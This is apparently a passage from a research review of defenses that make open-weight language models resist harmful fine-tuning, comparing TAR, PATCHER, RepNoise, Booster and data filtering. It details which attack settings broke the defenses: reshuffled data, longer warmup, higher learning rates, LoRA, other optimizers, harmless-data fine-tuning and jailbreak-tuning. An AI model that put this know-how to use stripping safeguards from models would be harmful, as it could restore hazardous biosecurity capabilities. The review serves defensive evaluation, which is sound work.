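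Experiments on text attacks, which don't change the model's weights, also found that the choice of simulated attacker matters. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) trained AI agents to resist manipulation by an attacking model. Later attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time when a weaker model played the attacker in training, compared with 40.0% when a stronger one did. *AEGIS* (2025), which studied instructions hidden in a model's input, reports that a defender trained against a fixed set of attacks detected fewer new attacks than one trained against an attacker that kept adapting.

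### How close the tests were to the training attacks

All 26 biosecurity tests ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the attacks simulated in training, but otherwise resembled them. The table compares each test with the most similar of the six simulated attacks, ignoring length.

| What the test changed | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing except length | 4 |
| Data: harmless text only | 2 |
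| Data: biology texts absent from training | 2 |
| Optimizer | 6 |
| Batch size | 4 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 4 |
| LoRA instead of training all the weights | 2 |
| Learning rate | 1 |
| Learning rate and schedule together | 1 |

Twenty-one tests changed one setting, and one changed two. No test combined LoRA with new data, for instance, although an attacker could easily do so.

Some of these tests probably used weak attacks. Four of the six optimizer tests used Adadelta or stochastic gradient descent at learning rates suited to AdamW. Both optimizers normally need much higher rates, so these attacks may barely have changed the weights. *TamperBench* searched over several optimizers for LoRA attacks and found none that beat AdamW. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 did strengthen the attack, raising the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to 0.70.

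The tests also never used a learning rate above 0.00004, the highest one simulated in training. The only new rate was a tenth of the lower of the two simulated rates. The tests would therefore not reveal a weakness to larger steps, such as the one the shallow loss had in the toy example.

Tamirisa and colleagues interpret TAR's uneven protection against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates as a sign that it is sensitive to the attacks sampled in training. Only four of the 26 tests cover LoRA or unfamiliar learning rates, so they have little effect on the average. To use invented figures, the average would be 35.2% if four attacks restored the full 70.5% and the other 22 left the model at 28.8%. An attacker facing such a model would use one of the four.

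### Longer simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each. The attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before dropping, and longer simulated attacks made the plateau higher and longer. When they repeated the attack five times on a 64-step version, with the data in a different order each time, the plateau lasted for 500 steps every time, but the results varied after that.

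This is good evidence that a short simulation can protect against a much longer attack of the same kind. It is less clear that length alone made the difference, because with 750 updates, the 8-step version trains on 6,000 steps of simulated attack and the 64-step version on 48,000. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation would do better with 64-step attacks or a larger number of 8-step attacks.

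PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, reduces the computation needed for long simulated attacks by reusing each attack's displacement of the model's weights. It used one 300-step attack for 1,000 defense updates, then ran a new attack on the improved model. Each update gave equal importance to refusing at the current weights and at the displaced weights. Fifteen rounds took 4,500 attack steps, whereas a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million.

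They varied this simulated attacker in three ways, mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model:

- **Length.** Simulating 50 steps gave little protection. Results improved quickly up to 300 steps, and further increases brought smaller gains.
- **Freshness.** With a new displacement every 200 updates, the attacked model fulfilled 8.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. The figure was 11.0% at every 500 updates and 18.2% at every 1,000.
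- **Weight in training.** Giving the displaced model more importance steadily lowered attack success. When it was all that counted, training could become unstable and leave the model writing incoherent text.

The developers suggest that the gains from simulating longer attacks taper off because the real attacker uses different data, so the weights in the simulated and real attacks diverge more as both attacks get longer. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, simulating more steps cannot make up for the difference in data.

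### PATCHER's results against other attacks

The standard test attack ran for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, it succeeded 20.9% of the time against PATCHER and 51.1% against a model with plain refusal training. Averaged over a range of attack lengths, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 51.4%, 40.5% and 44.1% on the three sets, relative to plain refusal training, and its advantage stayed about the same as the attacks got longer. But the longer attacks just made more passes over the same small dataset, and the protection weakened when the attacker had more examples.

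The size of the lead depends heavily on the judge. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max, a language model that scored each answer for harmfulness. When the developers had four other language models judge the standard test, PATCHER stayed ahead under every one, but its average lead shrank from 30 points to between 3 and 6. They also had a student label 650 answers by hand. The student disagreed with 19% to 26% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" labels, depending on the test set. The results below all rely on Qwen3-Max, so the direction of a change is more trustworthy than its size.

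| Change to the attack | Success against plain refusal training | Success against PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Harmful examples from Toxic-DPO | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| RMSProp instead of AdamW | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| LoRA at five times the learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| A preference loss, then ordinary fine-tuning (two versions) | 40.7–46.8% | 42.1–44.6% |
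| Training against refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning (two versions) | 21.3–36.5% | 28.1–29.9% |

The attack in the "None" row matched the simulated attacks in learning rate, optimizer and source of harmful text, and PATCHER did best against it by a wide margin. Raising the learning rate takes the attacker no extra effort, yet it tripled the attack's success against PATCHER. Part of that increase isn't specific to PATCHER, because the same change also made the attack stronger against plain refusal training. PATCHER's lead over plain refusal training is therefore a better measure, and it fell from 30 points to 15.5. When the attacker used the preference loss, which rewards the model for preferring harmful answers to refusals, that lead more or less disappeared.

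The developers traced this last failure during the attack and found that the model's probability of refusing dropped sharply after about 500 steps, which does not happen under ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the two losses push the weights in different directions and that PATCHER had been trained against only one of them. The RMSProp result also qualifies the finding in *TamperBench*, because the choice of optimizer can matter a good deal when a defense has been trained against only one.

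The order of the data also mattered, though less than for TAR. The attack succeeded 30.8% of the time with harmless examples first and harmful ones last, and 21.9% of the time in the reverse order, probably because ending on harmless data restores some of the refusals.

The PATCHER paper calls these tests adaptive attacks, but most are changes that an attacker might make without knowing about PATCHER. An adaptive attack in the stricter sense would use knowledge of the method, for example by looking for harmful weight changes that its displacements did not cover. The paper reports the unfavorable results, names the learning rate and the optimizer as weaknesses, and proposes simulating more kinds of attack as a remedy.

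Their comparison with TAR is hard to interpret. In the standard test, attacks on their TAR model succeeded 88% of the time on average, much more often than attacks on a model with plain refusal training. For most of these comparisons, they trained TAR themselves, starting from models with no refusal training, and they don't describe adding it first. TAR's original refusal version started from a model that already refused. The poor result may therefore be due more to the starting point than to the 64-step simulations.

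### The argument over simulating attacks at all

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, argue against adding simulated attacks because developers cannot anticipate unknown attacks and no simulation captures how much real ones vary. Their alternative, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, works during fine-tuning. It trains the model on the customer's examples and a set of refusals at the same time, and gives each customer example a weight. Examples that the model fits poorly compared with the rest lose weight. Harmful examples conflict with the refusals, so the model tends to fit them poorly, and they end up with little influence.

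Hu and colleagues compared the scheduler mainly with Booster, which simulates a single harmful step. When 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, 8.3% of the Booster model's answers to test prompts were unsafe. This rose to 25.5% with 20% harmful examples and 77.2% with 50%. Even at 10%, new kinds of harmful text raised the share of unsafe answers to 18.2% on one unfamiliar dataset and 26.8% on another. With the scheduler, fewer than 2% of answers were unsafe in all of these tests.

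These results show that Booster fails as attacks get stronger or less familiar, but not that simulating an attacker causes the failures. At a harmful share of 20%, Booster gave unsafe answers 25.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for RepNoise, which simulates no attacker, and 61.7% for plain refusal training. If simulating an attack made defenses brittle, one would expect Booster to do worse than the other two.

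The scheduler works better than the other defenses because, unlike them, it sees the attacker's actual data and controls the training run. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use the scheduler, but someone who downloads the weights will leave it out. For open-weight models, then, Hu and colleagues have identified a limit of simulation but have not offered a replacement. They also did not test TAR, whose simulated attacks are 64 times as long as Booster's.

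TAR's experiments are the strongest evidence that training against simulated attacks can protect against different ones. Training against 64-step fine-tuning attacks protected the model against 500-step attacks, and adding one kind of attack to the training fixed a serious weakness while improving the results against others. Developers can also add attacks other than fine-tuning, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) did by adding training against abliteration on top of TAR or SEAM. But a 500-step attack is still a longer version of an attack used in training, and adding a new attack helps only if the developer finds the weakness before releasing the weights.

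Tests by a defense's own developers are poorly suited to finding such holes. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their 26 attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions, and then changed the training to withstand at least one kind. The final model was therefore tested on attacks that had helped to shape it, and none of the 26 was clearly held out from both training and tuning. Developers can also make the same mistake in training and testing. TAR's first tests reused data orders from its training, an error that Tamirisa and colleagues found only after Qi and colleagues had rerun the attacks.

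## Independent re-runs of released defended models

Qi and colleagues attacked two defended models that other groups had released: the biosecurity version of TAR, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat defended with RepNoise, which does not simulate an attacker. They chose these two because the developers of each had clearly stated which attacks the defense should withstand and what would count as failure. Small changes to the published attacks, within the limits the developers had set, were enough to break both models.

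The developers of RepNoise and TAR considered only attackers who fine-tune the model. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008. They also warned that higher rates could break the defense, so Qi and colleagues ran their main tests at the same three rates. In the first TAR preprint, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR resisted nearly all of the 28 attacks they tested, which ran for up to 5,000 steps.

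TAR's biosecurity model has two released versions. For the first, the training text meant to preserve ordinary abilities included many biology passages, so the training partly preserved the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues removed those passages and released a second version, and at their request Qi and colleagues used it for the main tests. The second version answered 28.1% of the biosecurity questions correctly before any attack. The final TAR paper reports the same figure, so it probably describes the same weights.

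### The same attacks, run five times

RepNoise's original test code presented the harmful examples in a fixed order and had the model always choose the most likely next word, so every rerun gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times, using a different random seed to set the order each time. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

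With shuffling turned off, the re-run reproduced RepNoise's published figures. Those figures were reported correctly, but the same attack can produce many other results.

For TAR, they reran three published attacks, each with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the biology text that TAR's own simulated attacks had used. The first attack differed from one of the simulated attacks only in length. The second used half as many examples per step, and the third added a short warmup. In the published results, the first attack brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back to only about 45%, and the other two failed completely. In the re-runs, the best of five tries exceeded 60% for each attack, compared with about 70% for the undefended model. The published figures were again within the range of the five runs.

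An attacker can easily make five attempts, which take 5,000 fine-tuning steps in total, about a tenth of the 48,000 steps that TAR's training uses to simulate attacks. The attacker can also test each resulting model and keep the best, so the average over the five runs matters much less than the maximum.

Zhang's (2025) MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reports the same inconsistency. TAR made models harder to tamper with than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others. The thesis covered both full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small number of parameters.

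### Different code and different settings

Qi and colleagues next replaced each group's fine-tuning code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. With the new trainer, attacks on the RepNoise model did as much damage as attacks on the undefended one, and attacks on TAR became more reliable.

The RepNoise comparison, however, changed the training targets as well as the trainer. The original code trained the attacked model to predict every token, including the question and the padding that brings short examples to a common length. The new code trained it to predict only the answers. Part of the original attack's training was therefore wasted, and RepNoise was probably tested against a weaker attack than its developers intended.

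Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it, which could have distorted the results in either direction. They therefore built a new attack set of up to 4,986 examples and a separate test of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two or with the defense's training data. They still found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

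They also attacked TAR with a different learning-rate schedule. One of the published attacks raised the learning rate over the first 30 steps and then held it constant. Their version took longer to raise the rate and then lowered it gradually. The original schedule gave erratic results and sometimes failed, but the new one largely restored the model's biosecurity knowledge every time. They estimated that the two attacks took the same amount of computation.

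Qi and colleagues found with both sets of code that LoRA attacks also worked against TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported this weakness in their first preprint, and suggested that future work could easily fix it by adding such attacks to the training. Qi and colleagues estimate that the LoRA attack took about 20% less computation than the equivalent attack on all the weights, so an attacker would have no reason to avoid it. They object to the preprint's use of an average to summarize its results, because only two of the 28 attacks in the average used LoRA, while 20 fine-tuned on the same biology dataset with different settings.

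### Why gentler first steps defeat TAR

TAR did make some attacks less reliable. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and gradient size at each step. In attacks with no warmup or a short one, the gradients became enormous within the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the attack then made large, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model. With the longer warmup, the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

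Warmup shortens the attacker's first steps but doesn't change the first gradient, which depends only on the released weights and the first batch of text. AdamW's first step normally moves each weight by only about the learning rate, so the explosion suggests that the loss changes sharply within that short distance of the released weights. The steep version of the one-weight toy example had a similar weakness, because small steps succeeded where larger ones overshot.

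All six of TAR's simulated biosecurity attacks began at the full learning rate with no warmup. TAR's training objective rewards evenly spread predictions on hazardous text after the attack, so weights that make such an attack fail in its first few steps would score well. The objective gives the same reward to a copy that can no longer predict anything as to one that only failed to relearn biology. Such a breakdown would also explain why models that withstood an attack did badly on general knowledge afterwards.

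If this account is right, much of TAR's protection is a form of gradient obstruction. The knowledge is still in the weights, but an attack with the simulated settings tends to break the model before recovering the knowledge. LoRA may avoid this problem because its added matrices normally contribute nothing at the start of training and change the model only slightly in the first steps. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

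They also did not train a version of TAR against attacks with longer warmup, which would most directly test whether the simulated settings caused the weakness. TAR's training lacked warmup and the defense failed against attacks that used it, which suggests a connection, but results from a single defended model can't show what different training would have produced.

### Signs that the knowledge was still there

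If a defense has really removed some knowledge, fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues tested this on both models.

In two experiments, the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions after being fine-tuned on just 100 harmless examples. One experiment used harmless questions answered in the voice of an unusually obedient character. The other used ordinary instructions and answers that earlier research had identified as likely to weaken refusals. So few harmless examples could hardly have taught the model the content of its harmful answers, so RepNoise must have left most of that content in place.

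For TAR, they used the "retain" text, which the training was designed to preserve. Fine-tuning on it with the gentler schedule largely restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions, though it took almost three times as much computation as the standard attack. The attack used all 42,426 passages in the retain set, the number listed in the first preprint, and Tamirisa and colleagues later said that their retain data had included biology. Some of the supposedly unrelated text may therefore have been relevant, which makes this evidence a little weaker.

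Another result avoids this problem. With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on the hazardous biology text also restored the model's accuracy on chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology passages contain little about breaking into computers, so the attack must have mostly restored access to knowledge the model already had.

Qi and colleagues raised the accuracy of the first version of TAR without fine-tuning it. The model did no better than guessing on the standard test, which compares the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and let the model answer in free text, accuracy was above 45%, as scored by GPT-4o or human labelers. Adding only the special marker that normally opens a text raised accuracy on the standard test from 24.0% to 39.8%.

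The second version fixed this weakness. Its accuracy stayed between 24.3% and 28.1% in all four combinations of chat format and opening marker. The biology passages in the first version's retain data are therefore the most likely cause of the weakness, and the result suggests that the simulated attacks contributed little to it.

### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in an appendix to the final paper, acknowledging both the contaminated retain data and a fault in the data loader, the code that feeds text to the model in batches. The text orders used in the tests were a subset of those used in training, when the loader should have put the text in a new random order for each test.

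Qi and colleagues had found how this could happen. A library function that prepares the loader for training could replace the random order with a fixed one, or the tester's seed with its own default. They avoided both problems by shuffling the text before passing it to the loader.

The fault could have made a large difference. A simulated attack of 64 steps, with 64 passages per step, uses 4,096 passages, and the biology attack set had only 6,046. A test that reused an order from training could therefore have begun by repeating a simulated attack almost exactly. The repetition would have come in the opening steps, when the gradients explode and TAR seems to provide most of its protection.

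After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the protection held for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000, so they narrowed their claim.

| Biosecurity results | First preprint | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Length of attacks | 1,000 steps (26 attacks) or 5,000 steps (2 attacks) | 500 steps |
| TAR's average accuracy after attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
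| LLMU's average accuracy after attacks | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| RMU's average accuracy after attacks | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Average reduction from also simulating the harmless-then-hazardous attack | 18.9 points | 9.7 points |

The final paper leaves out the two 5,000-step attacks, which the preprint had called the strongest, and halves the length of the other 26. TAR's average still got worse, but so did those of LLMU and RMU, the two unlearning methods without simulated attacks. TAR's lead over LLMU fell only slightly, from 26.9 points to 26.1. The revision therefore shortened the period for which TAR's developers claim protection much more than it reduced TAR's advantage over these weak baselines.

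The two groups now largely agree about 1,000-step attacks, since both find that the same attack sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. They have not settled what happens at 500 steps. The final TAR tests include some attacks with a short warmup and some that repeatedly restart the learning rate, but none with the longer warmup and gradual decline that worked every time for Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues measured accuracy after 1,000 steps, not 500. Because the attacker's loss fell smoothly under their schedule instead of staying on a high plateau, I expect the attack to succeed in fewer than 1,000 steps, though probably not in as few as an attack on an undefended model.

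### Damage that the original tests missed

Tamirisa and colleagues measured TAR's effect on ordinary usefulness mainly with multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests, before any attack, and found much more damage.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
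| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The multiple-choice score fell far less than most of the others. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three. A mathematics problem requires several lines of coherent working, and TAR's model often produced strings of unrelated word fragments instead.

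These figures also favor TAR, because Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without the opening marker and reported the better result. With the marker, TAR's model solved 0.1% of the school mathematics problems and none of the programming tasks. The marker changed the undefended model's scores on those two tests by less than four points.

TAR's second version also often answered harmless biology questions with gibberish. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions with GPT-4o's help, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked that none had any bearing on weapons. They measured the gibberish with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model (here the older GPT-2) to predict. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second. Removing the biology passages from the retain data had closed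 the loophole in the first version, but the model also got worse at answering ordinary biology questions.

The last two rows of the table show that TAR's biosecurity training also made the model more likely to fulfill harmful requests in general, possibly because it undid some of the model's original refusal training. A developer who tested only for biology knowledge would have missed this.

### What RepNoise's failures imply about simulation

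Like TAR, RepNoise failed when the attacker reshuffled the data, switched to a standard trainer or fine-tuned on harmless examples. RepNoise is trained without a simulated attacker, so simulation can't have caused its failures, and the same failures in TAR are poor evidence against training with a simulated attacker.

RepNoise and random mapping, the first stage of TAR, both push activations on harmful text toward random values, so both may hide knowledge in a similar way that a little fine-tuning can undo. This similarity makes RepNoise an imperfect comparison for TAR, and the two models also differ in their starting weights and in what they were meant to prevent. Random mapping alone is a better comparison. It protected much less well than the full method in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, so simulating attacks seems to have added some protection.

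The effect of the learning-rate schedule is the best evidence that TAR depends on its simulated attacker. TAR's simulated attacks had neither a warmup nor a gradual decline in learning rate, and adding both to an unreliable attack made it reliable without extra compute. RepNoise's failures do not offer another explanation for TAR's, because RepNoise's published attacks already included both.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends on how many tries the attacker gets. With one try of 1,000 steps, an attack with the simulated settings may well fail while the gentler one succeeds, which would be a real gap. With five tries, both attacks restore most of the knowledge and the gap nearly disappears, because TAR is then weak even against the attacks it was trained on. A comparison at 500 steps, where TAR's protection is steadier, would be more informative.

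## Longer attacks and searches over many attack settings

Qi and colleagues broke TAR and RepNoise by making small changes to published attacks while keeping their length about the same. An attacker can also fine-tune for longer, or try many settings and keep the best result. Two studies from 2026 tested these options on a much wider range of defenses. Their results also allow a rough comparison between defenses that simulate an attacker and those that don't.

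### Fine-tuning for longer

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to each of four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step of harmful fine-tuning. CTRAP trains the model so that, after that step, it outputs only a fixed error token in ordinary conversation, which is meant to make it useless to the attacker. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning train against small disturbances to the activations or weights, while SDD trains without any simulated attack or disturbance.

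They attacked all the defended models, and an undefended copy of each original model, with the same LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful requests and answers. Each attack made three passes over this data, or 3,375 steps. They ran the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs against defended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.

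In all 72 runs, harmfulness rose between release and the end of the run, by 0.372 on average. An increase alone is weak evidence that a defense broke, since the smallest was only 0.022, and comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished three passes with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

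Results on the other models varied more. These four runs all used the highest learning rate:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

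The attack on Vaccine made the model more capable as well as more harmful. CTRAP's model lost some capability, but far less than its training is meant to cause. With VAA, though, the attacker ended up with a badly damaged Qwen3, whose score of 0.255 is about what guessing gives on four-option questions.

VAA on Zephyr is the only clear exception, with a harmfulness score that stayed below 0.069 at all three learning rates. However, the defended model's capability before any attack was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. A less capable model gives less useful answers to harmful requests, which lowers its harmfulness score. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3 defended with VAA started with similar capability and became much more harmful. VAA also uses a trial harmful fine-tuning to find which refusals the model forgets, then gives those examples more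 weight in training. But VAA failed on Llama-3.1, and each run used only one random seed, so its success on Zephyr is weak evidence for the method.

In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, over about the same period as in the undefended models. Most of the defenses therefore failed before the extra passes began, and the length of the attack mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Booster and CTRAP, which simulate one step, failed as expected against an attack of thousands of steps, but SDD, which simulates none, also failed on Llama-3.1. None of the six defenses simulates a long attack the way TAR and PATCHER do, so the study can't show whether longer simulations would have worked better.

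### Searching for the best settings

*TamperBench* gave the attacker many tries. Its developers tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released. They used nine attacks:

- harmful fine-tuning of all the weights, with LoRA, or on harmful text translated into French
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak (wording meant to get around refusals)
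- fine-tuning on harmless text, with all the weights or with LoRA
- an attack that leaves the weights alone and optimizes the numerical vectors the model receives as input

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of learning rate, number of steps, schedule and prompt format, using earlier results to choose later combinations. The attacker kept the most harmful model that had lost at most 10% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test with ten options per question. Without this limit, the search sometimes selected a model that had lost much of its general ability. In the most harmful run for Qwen3-8B, for example, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

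Each attack in the search ran for at most 1,024 steps, so 40 tries took at most about 41,000 steps, fewer than the number of simulated attack steps in TAR's training.

Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, with an average score of 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA. Smaller searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached 0.88 and 0.93, so the larger models were no more resistant.

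Among the released defenses, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from formatting, because TAR's model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When a language model graded the answers and accepted other formats, the score rose only to 0.24.

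This damage makes TAR's 0.12 advantage hard to interpret. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a damaged model scores lower even when it complies. *TamperBench* shows this effect in small undefended models, which refused about as often as larger ones after an attack but gave poorer answers. The 10% limit doesn't correct for this effect because it applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who tampered with TAR only had to keep its MMLU-Pro score above about 0.16.

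Effective attacks on TAR existed, though they were harder to find than attacks on the undefended model. Averaged over the malicious attacks, TAR's model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. With a different judge, a small model fine-tuned to predict StrongREJECT scores, average harmfulness was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

### Weak and strong attacks

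*TamperBench* also reimplemented seven defenses and applied them to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Most made little difference. The paper suggested that some might have failed because their designers had weaker attackers in mind, so it then tuned two of the defenses against a deliberately weak attack.

The weak attack ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training examples were harmful. At 16 examples per step, the model saw roughly 20 harmful examples. The developers searched for the best version of this attack on each undefended model and kept it fixed while tuning the defense's settings against it. They then ran two new searches against the tuned model, one over weak attacks and one over full-strength LoRA attacks, which used 1,350 harmful examples and up to 1,024 steps.

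Tuning helped against the weak attack. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A simplified version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases. But under the strong attack, every defended model reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

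The strong attack had a much larger budget than the attack used for tuning, so this result doesn't fit the definition of overfitting to the tuning attack, though it looks similar. The result within the weak budget is encouraging. The developers tuned Booster against one fixed attack, and its protection on Qwen3 held up when a new search varied the learning rate, schedule and prompt format. Booster simulates just one step, so it had never trained against this range of settings, but its protection covered them as long as the attack stayed small.

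The simplified TAR also differs from the original in simulating only one step of the attack. The experiment therefore shows that tuning can't make a defense trained with one-step simulations withstand a strong attack, but it doesn't test longer simulations.

### Scoring the whole attack

Both studies ask how harmful a model can become. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, proposed a single number that also reflects how long a defense lasts. Their example is a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing, which is better protected than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. They define the *tamper resistance integral* over an attack of *T* steps as

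$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

*S*(*t*) is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong after *t* steps, and *C*(*t*) is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them at each step means a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack, with the integral divided by *T*.

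Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four 500-step attacks on eleven models, taking the attacks from TAR's own tests, and measured each model every 100 steps.

| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended (highest score) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (lowest score) | 0.145 |

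Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point away from their original direction. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. LAT's lead of 0.005 over the undefended model means very little, because changing only the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model, Llama 3.1, was also a later release than the model LAT started from.

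TAR came last because of its low capability. (The paper's text gives its score as 0.161 instead of 0.145, which is still last.) Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. A model that had only lost its biology knowledge would guess and get about 25% right. TAR's average on the general tests, 0.144, was also below what guessing should give. The model probably failed to produce usable answers to many questions, as it did in *TamperBench*, and the formula counted those failures as safety on the biosecurity test and as low capability on the general tests.

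The integral is useful for comparing how quickly defenses weaken, but it averages over the whole attack and can hide a brief failure. A brief failure is enough for an attacker, who can stop at whichever step gives the best model. The integral also doesn't separate capability lost during the attack from capability the defense had already destroyed. TAR's low score is therefore good evidence that the released model is badly damaged, but little evidence of whether its protection extends to new attacks.

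### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

All the defenses so far modify a model that has already learned the harmful material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed that material from the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained at least two keywords typical of texts on dangerous biology. Their strong filter dropped every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the collection. A weaker version kept flagged documents in the final phase of training if a classifier rated them harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

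On the biosecurity questions that other models couldn't answer without reading the question, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. In a harder format, where models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. With the weaker filter, the general knowledge score fell only from 45.7% to 44.7%.

They then fine-tuned the models on biosecurity text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, twice with LoRA and twice updating all the weights. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models defended with circuit breaking, with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biosecurity scores. TAR and RepNoise had also failed similar tests with supposedly harmless data, and the contrast suggests that filtering leaves much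 less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that a 10,000-step attack on all the weights costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and argue that the real obstacle would be getting good data. The developers of the biosecurity dataset reported spending over $200,000 on it, its companion datasets and the accompanying tests. But the attack in this experiment used the finished dataset, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the difficulty of getting good data would slow an attacker down.

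O'Brien and colleagues also used one learning rate for all four runs, whereas *TamperBench* searched over a thousandfold range. Filtering has thus been tested against a much longer attack than most defenses have, but over a much narrower range of settings.

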